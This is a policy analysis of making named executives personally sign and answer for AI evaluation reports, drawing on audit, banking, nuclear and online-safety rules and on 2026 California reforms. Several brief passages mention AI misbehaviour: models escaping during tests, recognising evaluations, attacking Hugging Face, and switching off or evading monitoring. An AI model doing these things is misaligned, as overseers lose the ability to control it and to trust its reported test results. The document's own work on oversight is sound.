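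Burke, Hoitash and Hoitash (2019), in *Audit partner identification and characteristics*, reported that audit quality rose significantly in the first year of the American rule. They compared that year with the one before, so they could not rule out a general trend. Investors do not seem to have learned much from the names. *Do Investors Care Who Led the Audit?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024) notes that early studies found no significant market reaction when the forms appeared.

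Where the partner's name appears is not enough to explain the difference between the British and American results. A British partner signs the report itself, while an American partner's name appears on a form that few people open. But Dutch partners also had to start signing the report, and Blay and colleagues (2014), in *Audit quality effects of an individual audit engagement partner*, found no substantial improvement when they compared Dutch audits before and after that change, and with British audits.

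### Does the act of signing make people more honest?

The US regulator had hoped that signing would have a psychological effect of its own. In 2012 five researchers published what looked like strong support for this. They reported that people were more honest when they signed a declaration at the top of a form, before filling it in, than when they signed at the bottom.

Two of their experiments took place in a laboratory, with 101 and 60 participants. People solved number puzzles, reported their scores on a mock tax form, and were paid for each puzzle they claimed to have solved. The researchers secretly knew the true scores. A third study covered 13,488 customers of a car insurer, who had to report their cars' mileage. Customers who signed at the top reported driving about 10% more, which suggested honesty because higher mileage could raise their premiums. Governments in several countries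 began trying the idea on their own forms.

The result did not replicate. *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* (Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, 2020) reports six new studies with 5,794 people, which found no effect. All five of the original researchers took part. One study closely repeated the first laboratory experiment with 1,235 people, or about 600 in each group, compared with about 30 in each group in the original.

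The team also published the old insurance data. In 2021 a group of anonymous researchers and Data Colada, a blog that investigates suspicious research data, presented strong evidence that someone had fabricated it. Most real drivers cover a moderate distance, but in this dataset people were just as likely to have driven 40,000 miles as 10,000, and nobody had driven more than 50,000. The final readings also contained no more round numbers than chance would produce, although people who write down a mileage by hand often round it.

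The journal retracted the paper on 13 September 2021, in *Retraction for Shu et al., Signing at the beginning makes ethics salient* (2021). Data Colada later challenged the data from one of the laboratory experiments as well, in *Clusterfake*. The paper had carried five scientists' names for nine years, and the fabrication became known only after outsiders could open the data file.

The failed finding was about where people sign. Kristal and colleagues had too little evidence to decide whether people should sign at all. Two experiments had found no difference between signing at the bottom and not signing, while an unpublished one had found that signing at the top reduced cheating. In *Collective Honesty?*, a small laboratory study, 2 of 20 people who signed at the top exaggerated their scores, compared with 9 of 23 who did not sign. If one more signer had cheated, the difference would not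 have been statistically significant.

These experiments also tested only part of what a signature is supposed to do. The participants already knew how many puzzles they had solved, so the experiments measured only whether they would lie. An executive who signs a safety submission usually has to find out whether it is true, and none of the experiments measured whether signing makes people check.

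### Britain's Senior Managers regime

The Senior Managers and Certification Regime is meant to make senior people in finance find out what is happening in their firms. After the 2008 financial crisis, a UK parliamentary commission complained that senior bankers had avoided blame by claiming ignorance or "hiding behind collective decision-making". Parliament responded with rules that have applied to banks since March 2016 and now cover insurers and most other financial firms. Two regulators enforce them: the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which oversees the soundness of banks and insurers, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees how firms behave.

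Every senior manager has a statement of responsibilities, which lists the duties that person answers for. For example, a bank's chief operations officer is responsible for its internal operations and technology. The bank also draws up a map of who is responsible for what, which makes it less likely that a task is left unassigned. If the bank breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulators can penalise the manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. They do not have to prove that the manager knew about the breach, but unlike prosecutors in Park's case, they have to prove that the manager was careless.

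In 2023 the PRA fined Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of the bank TSB, £81,620. TSB had moved its customers to a new computer system in 2018, and many could not use their accounts afterwards. The PRA found that Abarca had not made sure TSB got enough assurance from its main supplier that the supplier was ready. His offence resembled that of an AI executive who accepts a test result without asking how staff obtained it, and it did not involve lying to anyone.

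In 2019 Barclays wrote to the FCA that its chief executive, Jes Staley, had not had a close relationship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Staley approved the letter but did not draft it. In 2023 the FCA decided to fine him and ban him from senior jobs in finance for recklessly approving a misleading letter. A tribunal reduced the fine in 2025 but upheld the ban. The case was unusually easy to bring against an individual because the letter was about Staley's own life, so he plainly knew the facts. An executive who approves a system card often would not have that first-hand knowledge.

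### What firms say and what regulators have measured

The official evidence on whether the regime works is mostly what firms told their regulator. The PRA surveyed 140 firms for its *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020), and about 95% said the regime was having a positive effect on individual behaviour. Reid, who gives the number of firms as 120, objects in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR* that this was less than a tenth of the roughly 1,500 institutions concerned. The main problem is that the firms were answering the body that supervises them and had good reason to sound positive, which a larger sample would not have fixed.

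Evidence of what firms did is less favourable, or at least less clear. Banks can cut an executive's pay after something goes wrong, but the PRA could not tell whether the regime had made such cuts larger or more frequent. Firms must also report breaches of the conduct rules. According to Simmons & Simmons' *PRA Report*, the PRA received 16 reports about senior managers in about four and a half years, when roughly 7,850 senior posts had approved holders, or about one report a year for every 2,200 posts. This low rate may mean that senior managers behaved very well or that firms were reluctant to report their own bosses.

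Penalties were rare too. MoneyAge's *Only 34 FCA investigations made in four and a half years* reports that between March 2016 and September 2020 the FCA opened 34 investigations under the regime, closed 11 without action and imposed one fine. The PRA says it relies mainly on supervision rather than enforcement. Its supervisors use the statements of responsibilities to decide whom to question about a new risk, often long before anyone has broken a rule. A count of fines does not capture this benefit. But the evaluation did not compare the banks with similar ones outside the regime, so it could not show how large the benefit was.

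The government and the regulators are reducing the paperwork. They consulted on changes in July 2025, and the regulators published their first set of final rules in April 2026, in the PRA's *PS12/26* (2026) and the FCA's *PS26/6* (2026). These rules simplify the statements of responsibilities and the rules on temporary replacements for managers, among other things. Most took effect on 24 April, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA and PRA finalise rules on SMCR Phase 1 reforms* (2026).

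HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) sets out larger changes that need new legislation. They are meant to halve the regime's burden while keeping senior managers personally accountable. Parliament would repeal the detailed statutory rules on statements of responsibilities and let the regulators write more flexible rules. Firms had complained that they had to update the statements even when a manager's duties changed for only a few weeks.

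The Treasury also plans to remove from the statute a requirement for firms to certify every year that certain less senior staff are fit for their jobs. Large firms said this meant thousands of assessments, and several respondents called the certificate a formality. Most of the 58 responses came from firms and trade bodies that would save money from the change, so they are not neutral. Their complaint is still plausible, because someone who signs the same certificate hundreds of times a year is unlikely to think hard about each one.

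### How large does a penalty have to be?

The threat of a penalty may discourage false statements even if signing has no psychological effect. In the simplest model, the expected penalty is the chance that investigators detect and prove the falsehood, multiplied by the sanction:

*expected penalty = chance of detection and proof × sanction*

Suppose a false statement about a dangerous ability lets a developer release a model earlier. The calculation below rests on these assumptions, which are illustrative figures and not estimates:

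- The early release earns the company an extra $5 million in profit.
- The executive who approves the statement gains $200,000 in bonuses.
- The company's fine is $1 million, the maximum under SB 53.
- The executive's fine is $250,000.
- A five-year ban from the industry costs the executive $500,000 a year compared with other work, or $2.5 million in total.
- The company and the executive care only about money, and treat a 10% chance of losing $1 million as a loss of $100,000.

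| Chance of detection and proof | Company fine | Personal fine | Five-year ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $20,000 | $5,000 | $50,000 |
| 10% | $100,000 | $25,000 | $250,000 |
| 50% | $500,000 | $125,000 | $1.25 million |
| Chance needed to cancel the gain | None is high enough | 80% | 8% |

On these assumptions, the company fine cannot make lying unprofitable, because the company would still be $4 million ahead if it were certain to be caught. The personal fine makes lying unprofitable for the executive only if they are very likely to be caught. The ban does so if the chance of being caught is just over 8% or higher, because the executive would lose much more than the bonus is worth.

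The chance probably differs among the three penalties, though. Suppose investigators discover one false statement in five. To penalize the company, they need only show that the statement was unreasonable, and they succeed half the time, so the chance is 10%. To ban the executive, they must also prove that the executive knew it was false, and they succeed one time in ten, so the chance is only 2%. The expected cost of the ban is then $50,000, a quarter of the bonus.

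Now suppose the law makes developers keep their test logs, and investigators discover 40% of false statements. With the logs and a signed list of the checks the executive made, they can prove the case against the individual in a quarter of those they discover. The chance of a ban rises to 10% and its expected cost to $250,000. That is more than the bonus, so in this example the ban deters the executive only when the records have been kept.

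A legislature could also deter the company by raising its fine. At a 10% chance of detection and proof, a fine of $50 million would cancel the $5 million gain. The European Union can fine companies up to 3% of turnover for misleading answers to the Commission, a maximum that exceeds $50 million for any company with a turnover above about $1.7 billion. A company facing such a fine would have its own reasons to discipline staff who exposed it to the risk. Personal liability is therefore most useful where legislators are unwilling to set large company fines, or where the decision-makers will have left with their bonuses before the company pays.

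The model leaves out lawsuits, lost customers and embarrassment, all of which may cost a developer more than $1 million. It also leaves out honesty, since many executives would not approve a false statement for any bonus.

### Side effects of personal liability

People who might be blamed for missing a problem may report problems that do not exist. Auditors, for example, must warn investors when they seriously doubt that a company can survive the next year. *U.S. Audit partner identification and auditor reporting* (2022) found that auditors gave this warning more often after the American naming rule began, and that the rate of false alarms also rose. A false alarm can harm a healthy company because lenders may refuse it credit.

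Accounting firms had also predicted that partners would protect themselves with unnecessary checks and consultations. The higher fees in Britain, and in one of the two main American comparisons, are consistent with this. But fees would also rise if partners did more useful work, so higher fees cannot show how much of the extra effort was defensive.

The audit studies provide little evidence about whether personal liability would make people who sign system cards disclose less, for example by cutting passages that express doubt. Auditors have to publish a report, and its wording is largely standard, while AI developers have much more freedom over what to put in a system card.

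There is little evidence on whether senior managers shift blame to their juniors. The PRA received 104 reports of misconduct about certified staff, the tier below senior managers, and 16 about senior managers. These numbers alone do not show that juniors took the blame for their managers, because firms certify far more people than they appoint to senior posts.

Personal liability may also make jobs harder to fill. Several firms told the Treasury that Britain's rules on individual accountability put off foreign candidates, especially Americans. The PRA's evaluation recorded a worry that firms would avoid risk by appointing managers who resembled the existing ones. Both accounts come from interested parties, and neither includes a count of candidates who turned down jobs.

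A company can cancel much of the effect of a personal fine by paying it for the executive or buying insurance that does. In the deterrence example, an executive whose employer repaid the $250,000 would have no financial reason to be careful, and the company would in effect have received a slightly larger fine. Insurers paid most of Volkswagen's settlement with its former executives. The FCA therefore forbids firms from paying the fines it imposes on their staff or insuring against them. An employer cannot serve a ban on an executive's behalf, although it could soften one with a generous severance payment.

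### Where naming people has worked

Naming a responsible person seems to help most where people previously faced few personal consequences for inaccurate reports. American audit partners already faced inspections, personal penalties from their regulator and investors' lawsuits, so publishing their names on a website added little. Cunningham and colleagues point out that British partners faced a lower risk of being sued, so a signature could affect them more. AI executives currently have little personal liability for their companies' safety submissions, so on this reasoning a signature could matter more for them too. The Dutch result is a reason for caution, because the Netherlands has a legal system similar to Britain's and its audits did not noticeably improve.

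Names are also useful when outsiders can follow the same person across reports. Australia has required audit partners to be identified since the 1970s. Researchers there combined the names with audit fees and lists of audit committee directors to find networks of companies linked by the same people. CPA Practice Advisor (2017) reports that auditors who relied heavily on fees from such a network had about a 3.3% chance of warning that a company might fail, compared with 7.3% for others. The names let researchers discover this pattern, though they did not stop the auditors from going easy on their clients. Doing the same for AI would take longer, because only a few companies publish system cards for frontier models and each might have one signatory.

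The British cases against individuals depended on a clear link between the person and a specific duty or statement. The PRA could fine Abarca because he was responsible for TSB's computer systems and it could examine the assurances he had accepted from the supplier. The FCA could ban Staley because he had approved a particular letter and his old emails contradicted it. If TSB had only promised that its management as a whole was overseeing the move, the PRA would have found it much harder to show which manager should have questioned the supplier further.

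## What should an attestation for AI evaluation reports say, and who should sign it?

No known AI law in force requires anyone at a frontier developer to sign an evaluation report, so a legislature that wanted a signature would have to borrow from other industries. New York lets financial executives choose between certifying compliance and admitting noncompliance. American nuclear rules punish people for lying to their employer as well as to the regulator. When Britain's communications regulator demands information from an online platform, it can make the platform name a responsible manager.

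### Certifying compliance or admitting a breach

The New York State Department of Financial Services supervises banks and insurers. Its *2023 DFS Cybersecurity Regulation* (2023) requires each firm to file one of two documents by 15 April every year. A certification states that the firm "materially complied" with the cybersecurity rules in the previous calendar year, and the firm must have records that demonstrate its compliance. An acknowledgment states that the firm did not comply. It must list every section the firm violated, describe the violations, and either give a timetable for fixing them or confirm that they have been fixed. The firm's highest-ranking executive and chief information security officer both sign the document, and the firm keeps the supporting records for five years.

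The certification used to be firms' only option. According to JD Supra's *Are You Ready for It?*, a firm that had discovered any breach could not certify compliance for that year, even if the breach was trivial and quickly fixed. This pressured executives to sign something untrue. In 2022 the department fined the cruise company Carnival $5 million over cybersecurity failures and found that several of its annual certifications had been improper. The company paid the fine, and the people who had signed the certifications did not.

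An AI developer could use an acknowledgment to report a missed deadline like the one Anthropic admitted in 2024. But the New York provision does not guarantee a lighter penalty for admitting a breach, and executives may prefer to call a breach immaterial. According to another JD Supra article, the department accepted that a firm could violate the rules and still certify material compliance.

### Lying to a colleague at a nuclear plant

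The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC)'s *§ 50.9 Completeness and accuracy of information* (1987) covers companies that run nuclear plants or apply to do so. The information they give the NRC and the records they are legally required to keep must be "complete and accurate in all material respects". A false entry in a required inspection log therefore breaks the rule even if the NRC never asks for the log.

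The company must also tell the NRC within two working days when it identifies information with significant implications for public safety. It breaks this duty only if it recognised that the information was significant, so a company that never analyses a worrying result has no duty to report it. An AI law that copied the two-day deadline would need a separate duty to investigate such results.

A companion rule for individuals, eCFR's *§ 50.5 Deliberate misconduct* (1998), forbids employees and contractors from deliberately submitting information they know is incomplete or inaccurate in a way that matters to the NRC. It applies to information they give the plant's owner as well as the NRC, so an inspector who invents a weld measurement breaks the rule by handing it to a supervisor. A similar AI rule would cover a tester who knowingly gave false scores to an honest signatory.

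The rule can be hard to enforce because it requires actual knowledge. David Geisen was an engineering manager at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant. In 2001 he approved letters to the NRC that overstated how thoroughly staff had inspected the reactor's lid, and in 2002 workers found that acid had eaten a large hole in it. A jury convicted Geisen of making false statements under section 1001. The NRC's staff also banned him from nuclear work for five years, but the agency's own licensing board overturned the ban because the staff had not proved that he knew the letters were false. The jury could convict him for deliberately avoiding the truth, but the ban required actual knowledge. An AI law that requires knowledge should therefore state that wilful blindness counts as knowledge.

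### Britain's named manager

The UK's Online Safety Act regulates social media and other online services. *Online Safety Act 2023, Section 103* (2023) lets Ofcom, the communications regulator, require a company to name a senior manager when it answers a request for information. The company chooses someone who can reasonably be expected to make sure it complies. Ofcom specifies in its guidance that this must be one individual, not a team, and expects that person to ensure that the answer is complete, accurate and on time.

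If the company knowingly or recklessly gives materially false information, it commits an offence. Under *Online Safety Act 2023, Section 110* (2023), the named manager also commits an offence if they failed to take "all reasonable steps" to prevent the company's. Prosecutors do not have to show that the manager knew the information was false. The manager has a defence if they did not know that the company had named them, so Ofcom normally asks for proof that they have acknowledged being named.

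This liability is narrow. RPC's *Criminal Liability for Senior Managers under the Online Safety Act* explains that the Act does not make directors criminally liable for everything their company does. Ofcom decides case by case whether to require a company to name a manager, based partly on the company's past cooperation. Ofcom is not known to have prosecuted a named manager, so there is no evidence yet of how courts would interpret "all reasonable steps".

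California could copy this without requiring signatures on system cards. Its Attorney General complains that OpenAI answered subpoenas with blog posts and redacted messages. If OpenAI had been required to name a manager responsible for that response, the state would at least know whom to ask about how the company searched its records.

### A specimen attestation

The following text is an illustration that no regulator has adopted or tested. It is written for a large frontier developer to attach to the evaluation report for a new model, with confidential details for regulators and auditors in the annexes.

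> **Specimen attestation (illustration only)**
>
> *Evaluation lead*
>
> 1. The results come from the model version identified in Annex A, which lists every difference between that version and the one we are releasing.
> 2. The report gives the result of every test our framework required and of any other test that pointed to a higher risk. Annex B lists the runs we discarded or repeated, with reasons.
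> 3. The people named in Annex C compared the reported scores with the test logs on the dates shown there.
>
> *Head of safety*
>
> 4. I believe the conclusions about risk in this report. The report discloses every limitation I know of that could change any of them.
>
> *Chief executive*
>
> 5. In testing and releasing this model, the company complied with its frontier AI framework in all material respects, except as stated in the report.
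> 6. I asked the other signatories and the head of internal audit about failed tests, incidents and disagreements. Annex D records my questions and their answers.
>
> *All signatories*
>
> 7. If I learn that a statement I signed was materially wrong when I signed it, or that a later change has made it misleading, I will tell the board within two working days. The company will publish a correction within five working days after that.

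Clause 1 is needed because developers often test several versions of a model, and the version in a given test is not always the one they release. If engineers give a model internet access after the tests, whoever prepares Annex A has to find out and record it.

Clause 2 lets staff leave out an optional test unless it pointed to a higher risk. A large developer may run hundreds of informal experiments, and requiring it to publish them all would make the important ones hard to find. But if it could choose freely which optional tests to report, it could run five and publish only the most reassuring. Annex B would have revealed the omission in the hypothetical report that described 50 safe runs and left out 30 earlier escapes.

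The dates in clause 3 follow the example of the quality assurance units in drug laboratories.

In clause 4, the head of safety states a belief because nobody can yet promise that a model lacks a dangerous ability. The clause's second sentence stops that belief from misleading readers who don't know how weak the test was. In the hypothetical biology test, it would have required the head of safety to disclose that staff counted 50 refusals as wrong answers. It would also require disclosure of any signs that the model recognised it was being tested.

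The exception in clause 5 works like New York's acknowledgment. A company would also use it to explain a disputed reading of the framework, such as OpenAI's reading for GPT-5.3-Codex. Readers could still disagree with the reading, but they would know before the release that the company had chosen it.

Clause 6 requires the chief executive to ask specific questions, which gives an honest tester who knows of a problem a clear opportunity to report it.

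Clause 7 extends the attestation beyond the day of signing. The two-day limit matches the nuclear rule, and the next five days roughly match what Novartis promised the FDA after the AveXis case. Some corrections will take longer, for example if staff have to repeat a test. The company could then publish a short warning first and the corrected result later.

### Who signs, and for what state of mind

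If only the chief executive signed, they would be attesting to hundreds of facts they had never seen. With three signers, each claim would be attested by someone better able to check it. The standards below are for personal liability, and the company would still be liable under SB 53.

| Signatory | Signs for | Personally liable if | Knowledge standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation lead | Measured facts and descriptions of method | A material error would have come to light in a reasonable check | Negligence |
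| Head of safety | Judgments about risk | They did not believe the conclusion, or were aware of a serious risk that it was unsound or that the report hid an important limitation | Recklessness |
| Chief executive | Compliance with the framework | They did not take reasonable steps to find out whether the company had complied | Negligence |

A negligence standard suits measured facts because they are easy to check. Someone can recount a score from the logs, and a careful evaluation lead can nearly always avoid liability. The lead should be able to rely on sub-certifications from the testers unless there is an obvious reason to doubt them. The lead would not be liable under this standard for an error hidden in another organisation's benchmark.

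The same standard would be too harsh for judgments. If a model later proved dangerous, a court would have to decide whether a reasonable expert would have predicted it, and experts disagree about how much testing is enough. A head of safety who feared being judged in hindsight might call every model dangerous. A recklessness standard would still cover someone who suspected that a test was too weak and signed anyway. The drawback is that a sincere but incompetent head of safety would escape personal liability, although the company might not.

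A knowledge standard would make the chief executive liable only for inaccuracies they knew about, which would give them a reason not to ask. A negligence standard removes that reason, and Britain already applies something similar to senior bankers. The chief executive's liability should cover how they sought the information, not every mistake that employees made.

The penalties should differ as well. A careless evaluation lead might lose the right to sign reports for a year. A long ban from the industry or a criminal charge should require proof that the person knew the statement was false or deliberately avoided finding out. Otherwise a copying error could end the career of the most junior of the three signatories.

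Some developers would have to create these jobs first. At a small developer, one person might fill two roles, and the form should state this so that readers know nobody else checked the judgment.

### Records and outside audits

The specimen would be hard to enforce without the test logs behind it. New York's five-year retention rule is a reasonable starting point, since SB 53 already requires developers to keep unredacted copies of published documents for the same period. Making a false entry in the logs a separate offence, as the nuclear rule does, would also help.

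Outside auditors could then compare the records with the report. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence readers can place in an audit:

- AAL-1 is the best of current practice. Auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mostly speak about one particular system. The paper recommends it as a baseline for all frontier AI.
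- AAL-2 gives auditors more confidential information and a wider view of the company, so they rely less on its word. The paper recommends it as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
- AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. Only at AAL-4 could auditors rule out material deception by the company.

A signature is therefore most useful at AAL-1, where a false statement by the developer could mislead the auditor as well as the public. At AAL-2, auditors could check more of the specimen, for example by interviewing staff about the answers in Annex D. Until AAL-4 is possible, even a good audit could miss a well-organised lie, and personal liability would remain one of the few deterrents to lying.

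Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to lapse automatically when their assumptions stop being true, because AI systems change within days or weeks. An attestation should lapse in the same way. If a developer gives a model new tools or removes a safeguard, clause 1 no longer describes what customers are using.

The paper is a policy proposal that has not been peer reviewed, and its authors are not all neutral. Brundage works for AVERI, which promotes AI auditing, and several co-authors work for organisations that test AI systems or might sell audits. The paper also says that its listed authors do not necessarily endorse every claim. Its four levels are still useful because they show how little current audits can guarantee.

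### Whistleblowers and leniency

Employees may know that an attestation is false long before an auditor does. The California Governor's Office (2025) described whistleblower protection as one of SB 53's main features. The Act added rules to California's Labor Code for "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not stop these employees from reporting certain problems to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a manager, or punish them for doing so.

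The employee needs reasonable cause to believe either that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken SB 53. A misleading evaluation report about catastrophic risk could violate SB 53, so a tester could report it without having to show that anyone was in danger.

If an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to a punishment such as dismissal, the developer must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway. A court can also order the developer to pay the employee's legal fees. Large developers must run an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to the person who reported a problem. The quarterly reports to officers and directors need not go to an officer whom the employee accuses.

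These rules don't cover contractors who run safety tests, because they are not employees, and may not cover engineers whose jobs don't include managing risk. California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report suspected crimes and other violations, so the engineers would have some protection, but the contractors might have much less. A law that requires attestations should protect everyone who supplies information for them.

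Signatories also need a reason to correct mistakes after publication. A law could waive the personal penalty for a careless error if the signatory reported it promptly, and reduce the company's fine if the company published the correction by the deadline. Waiving the company's fine entirely would let a developer publish an error in its favour, benefit from the publicity and correct it a month later without paying a fine. Nobody should receive leniency for a statement they knew was false when they signed it, or for an error they reported only after learning that an investigator had found it.

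### Reforms passed and proposed in 2026

California has started to regulate outside auditors without requiring developers to hire any. On 9 September 2026 Governor Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which CIO Dive describes as a framework for third-party evaluation and audits.

*SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026) gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for independent verification organizations. These organizations may accept payment from the developer they assess, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. The Act expressly does not require any developer to hire one. If someone sues over harm from a model, a court can consider an audit carried out under the Act's standards, but the audit does not settle the case.

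Some accounts of SB 813 describe earlier versions. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis for a July hearing, covers a draft that would have created a state commission to set both minimum and advanced safety standards. Legislators later removed the commission. The Institute for Law and AI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* states that the bill failed. It describes a version that would have shielded developers from some lawsuits. That version did not become law, but a weaker one did.

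AB 1405 comes closer to a personal attestation. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state must open a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, and from that date unregistered auditors may not carry out the audits the Act covers. Each audit report must include a signed and dated statement that the auditor followed the Act. Like the auditor signatures in the FRONTIER Act, this statement names the outside auditor but nobody on the developer's staff. Because it covers how the auditor did the work, an auditor could sign it truthfully even if the developer had supplied false records. AB 1405 also forbids auditors to punish their own employees for whistleblowing.

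The institute objects that developers will choose and pay their verifiers, who will have a financial reason to be lenient. It recommends compulsory liability insurance instead, because an insurer that misjudged a developer's risks would lose its own money. That could work well for common accidents, but an insurer would have little data to price a catastrophe that has never happened.

In August 2026, after its models attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation and to make developers monitor them for potential serious incidents, according to *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI defined those incidents as conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise that organisation's confidential information. An agent that switched off OpenAI's own monitoring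 would fall outside this definition, although OpenAI separately asked for stronger protection against models evading internal controls. None of the reported requests would require an officer to sign anything, and California is not known to have adopted them.

Anthropic published a proposal in June 2026 that would give outsiders more power to check a developer's claims. Under the framework quoted in the Assembly committee's analysis, an independent evaluator would see the unredacted risk report and system cards, question the company, and publish a review, which would have to state whether the evaluator disagreed with any of the report's main claims. A head of safety who expected such a review would have a strong reason to check the report's weak points before signing.

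President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Associated Press reported that the companies would police themselves through internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. Its reported terms do not require anyone to sign individual evaluation reports. But if a company falsely advertised that it followed the accord, the FTC might be able to treat the claim as deceptive.

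Academic proposals for something like a Sarbanes-Oxley Act for AI can differ considerably in what they take from the Act. Brundage and colleagues borrow its supervision of auditors. They want an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that oversees accounting firms, that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Their eight recommendations do not include a certificate signed by the developer's executives, and without one, an auditor working at AAL-1 would still depend on statements for which no named person was accountable.

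### Is the science too immature to certify?

Business groups have argued that even auditing AI is premature. Citizen Portal's summary of a legislative hearing reports that Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce opposed AB 1405 because AI auditing lacked objective standards. She warned that a register without clear standards would cause distrust and audits of inconsistent quality.

The objection is a strong one against certifying that a model is safe. For example, no signature could have made METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol reliable. But the specimen mostly covers facts that staff can report without better science, such as which version they tested, which runs they discarded and whether someone checked the logs. A signatory could truthfully state that METR had failed to get a robust result.

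Immature science is still a problem for clause 4. Readers may mistake a signed belief for a guarantee, especially if a newspaper reports only that the company "certified" the model. The form could reduce this risk by stating beside the signature that signing does not certify the model as safe. SB 813 requires the state to publish a similar disclaimer about its criteria. Some readers would ignore the form's disclaimer, which is a reason to keep the word "certified" out of the report's summary.

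### Would signing become a formality?

An executive who signs the same text for every model may stop reading it. Brundage and colleagues worry that audits could become a "checkbox exercise", and several British firms made a similar complaint about the annual certificates for their staff.

The annexes are meant to prevent this by making signatories supply new facts each time. An evaluation lead can sign a general promise of accuracy in a few seconds, but cannot list the discarded runs without asking the testers. If staff tested a model for three months and Annex B is empty, an auditor would know to start there. Limiting the duty to new and substantially modified frontier models would also keep the number of signatures small.

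None of this would stop a company from having a junior employee, or an AI model, fill in the annexes with plausible text. Regulators would have to check a random sample of annexes against the original logs. If they never did, signatories would probably learn that nobody read the annexes.

### Would the head of safety take the blame?

A safety head who signs for the most uncertain claims is an obvious person to blame when something goes wrong. Mark Forkner's lawyers called him a scapegoat for Boeing's engineers, and the four managers convicted in Braunschweig say they were scapegoats too. The risk is greater if the chief executive can overrule the safety head's recommendation against a release.

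Separate signatures help because the head of safety does not vouch for the scores or the company's compliance. Annex D would also record any warning the head of safety gave, making it hard for a chief executive to claim later that nobody had raised the problem. The head of safety should be able to attach a written dissent, which the company should have to send to the board and the state.

Refusing to sign is harder to protect. California's general whistleblower law forbids employers to punish staff for refusing to take part in something illegal. It would probably protect a safety head who refused to sign a statement they believed was false and unlawful, but it might not protect one who thought the evidence was too weak. The company could replace that person with someone more cooperative a week before the release, and readers would see only the new name.

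US securities rules require a listed company that changes its auditor to disclose the change promptly and describe certain recent disagreements with the old one. An AI law could similarly require a developer to report whether anyone had refused to sign an evaluation report, or had left a signing role in the previous six months. Many of those departures would have innocent explanations, but a regulator could ask a former signer, such as the head of safety, why they left the role.
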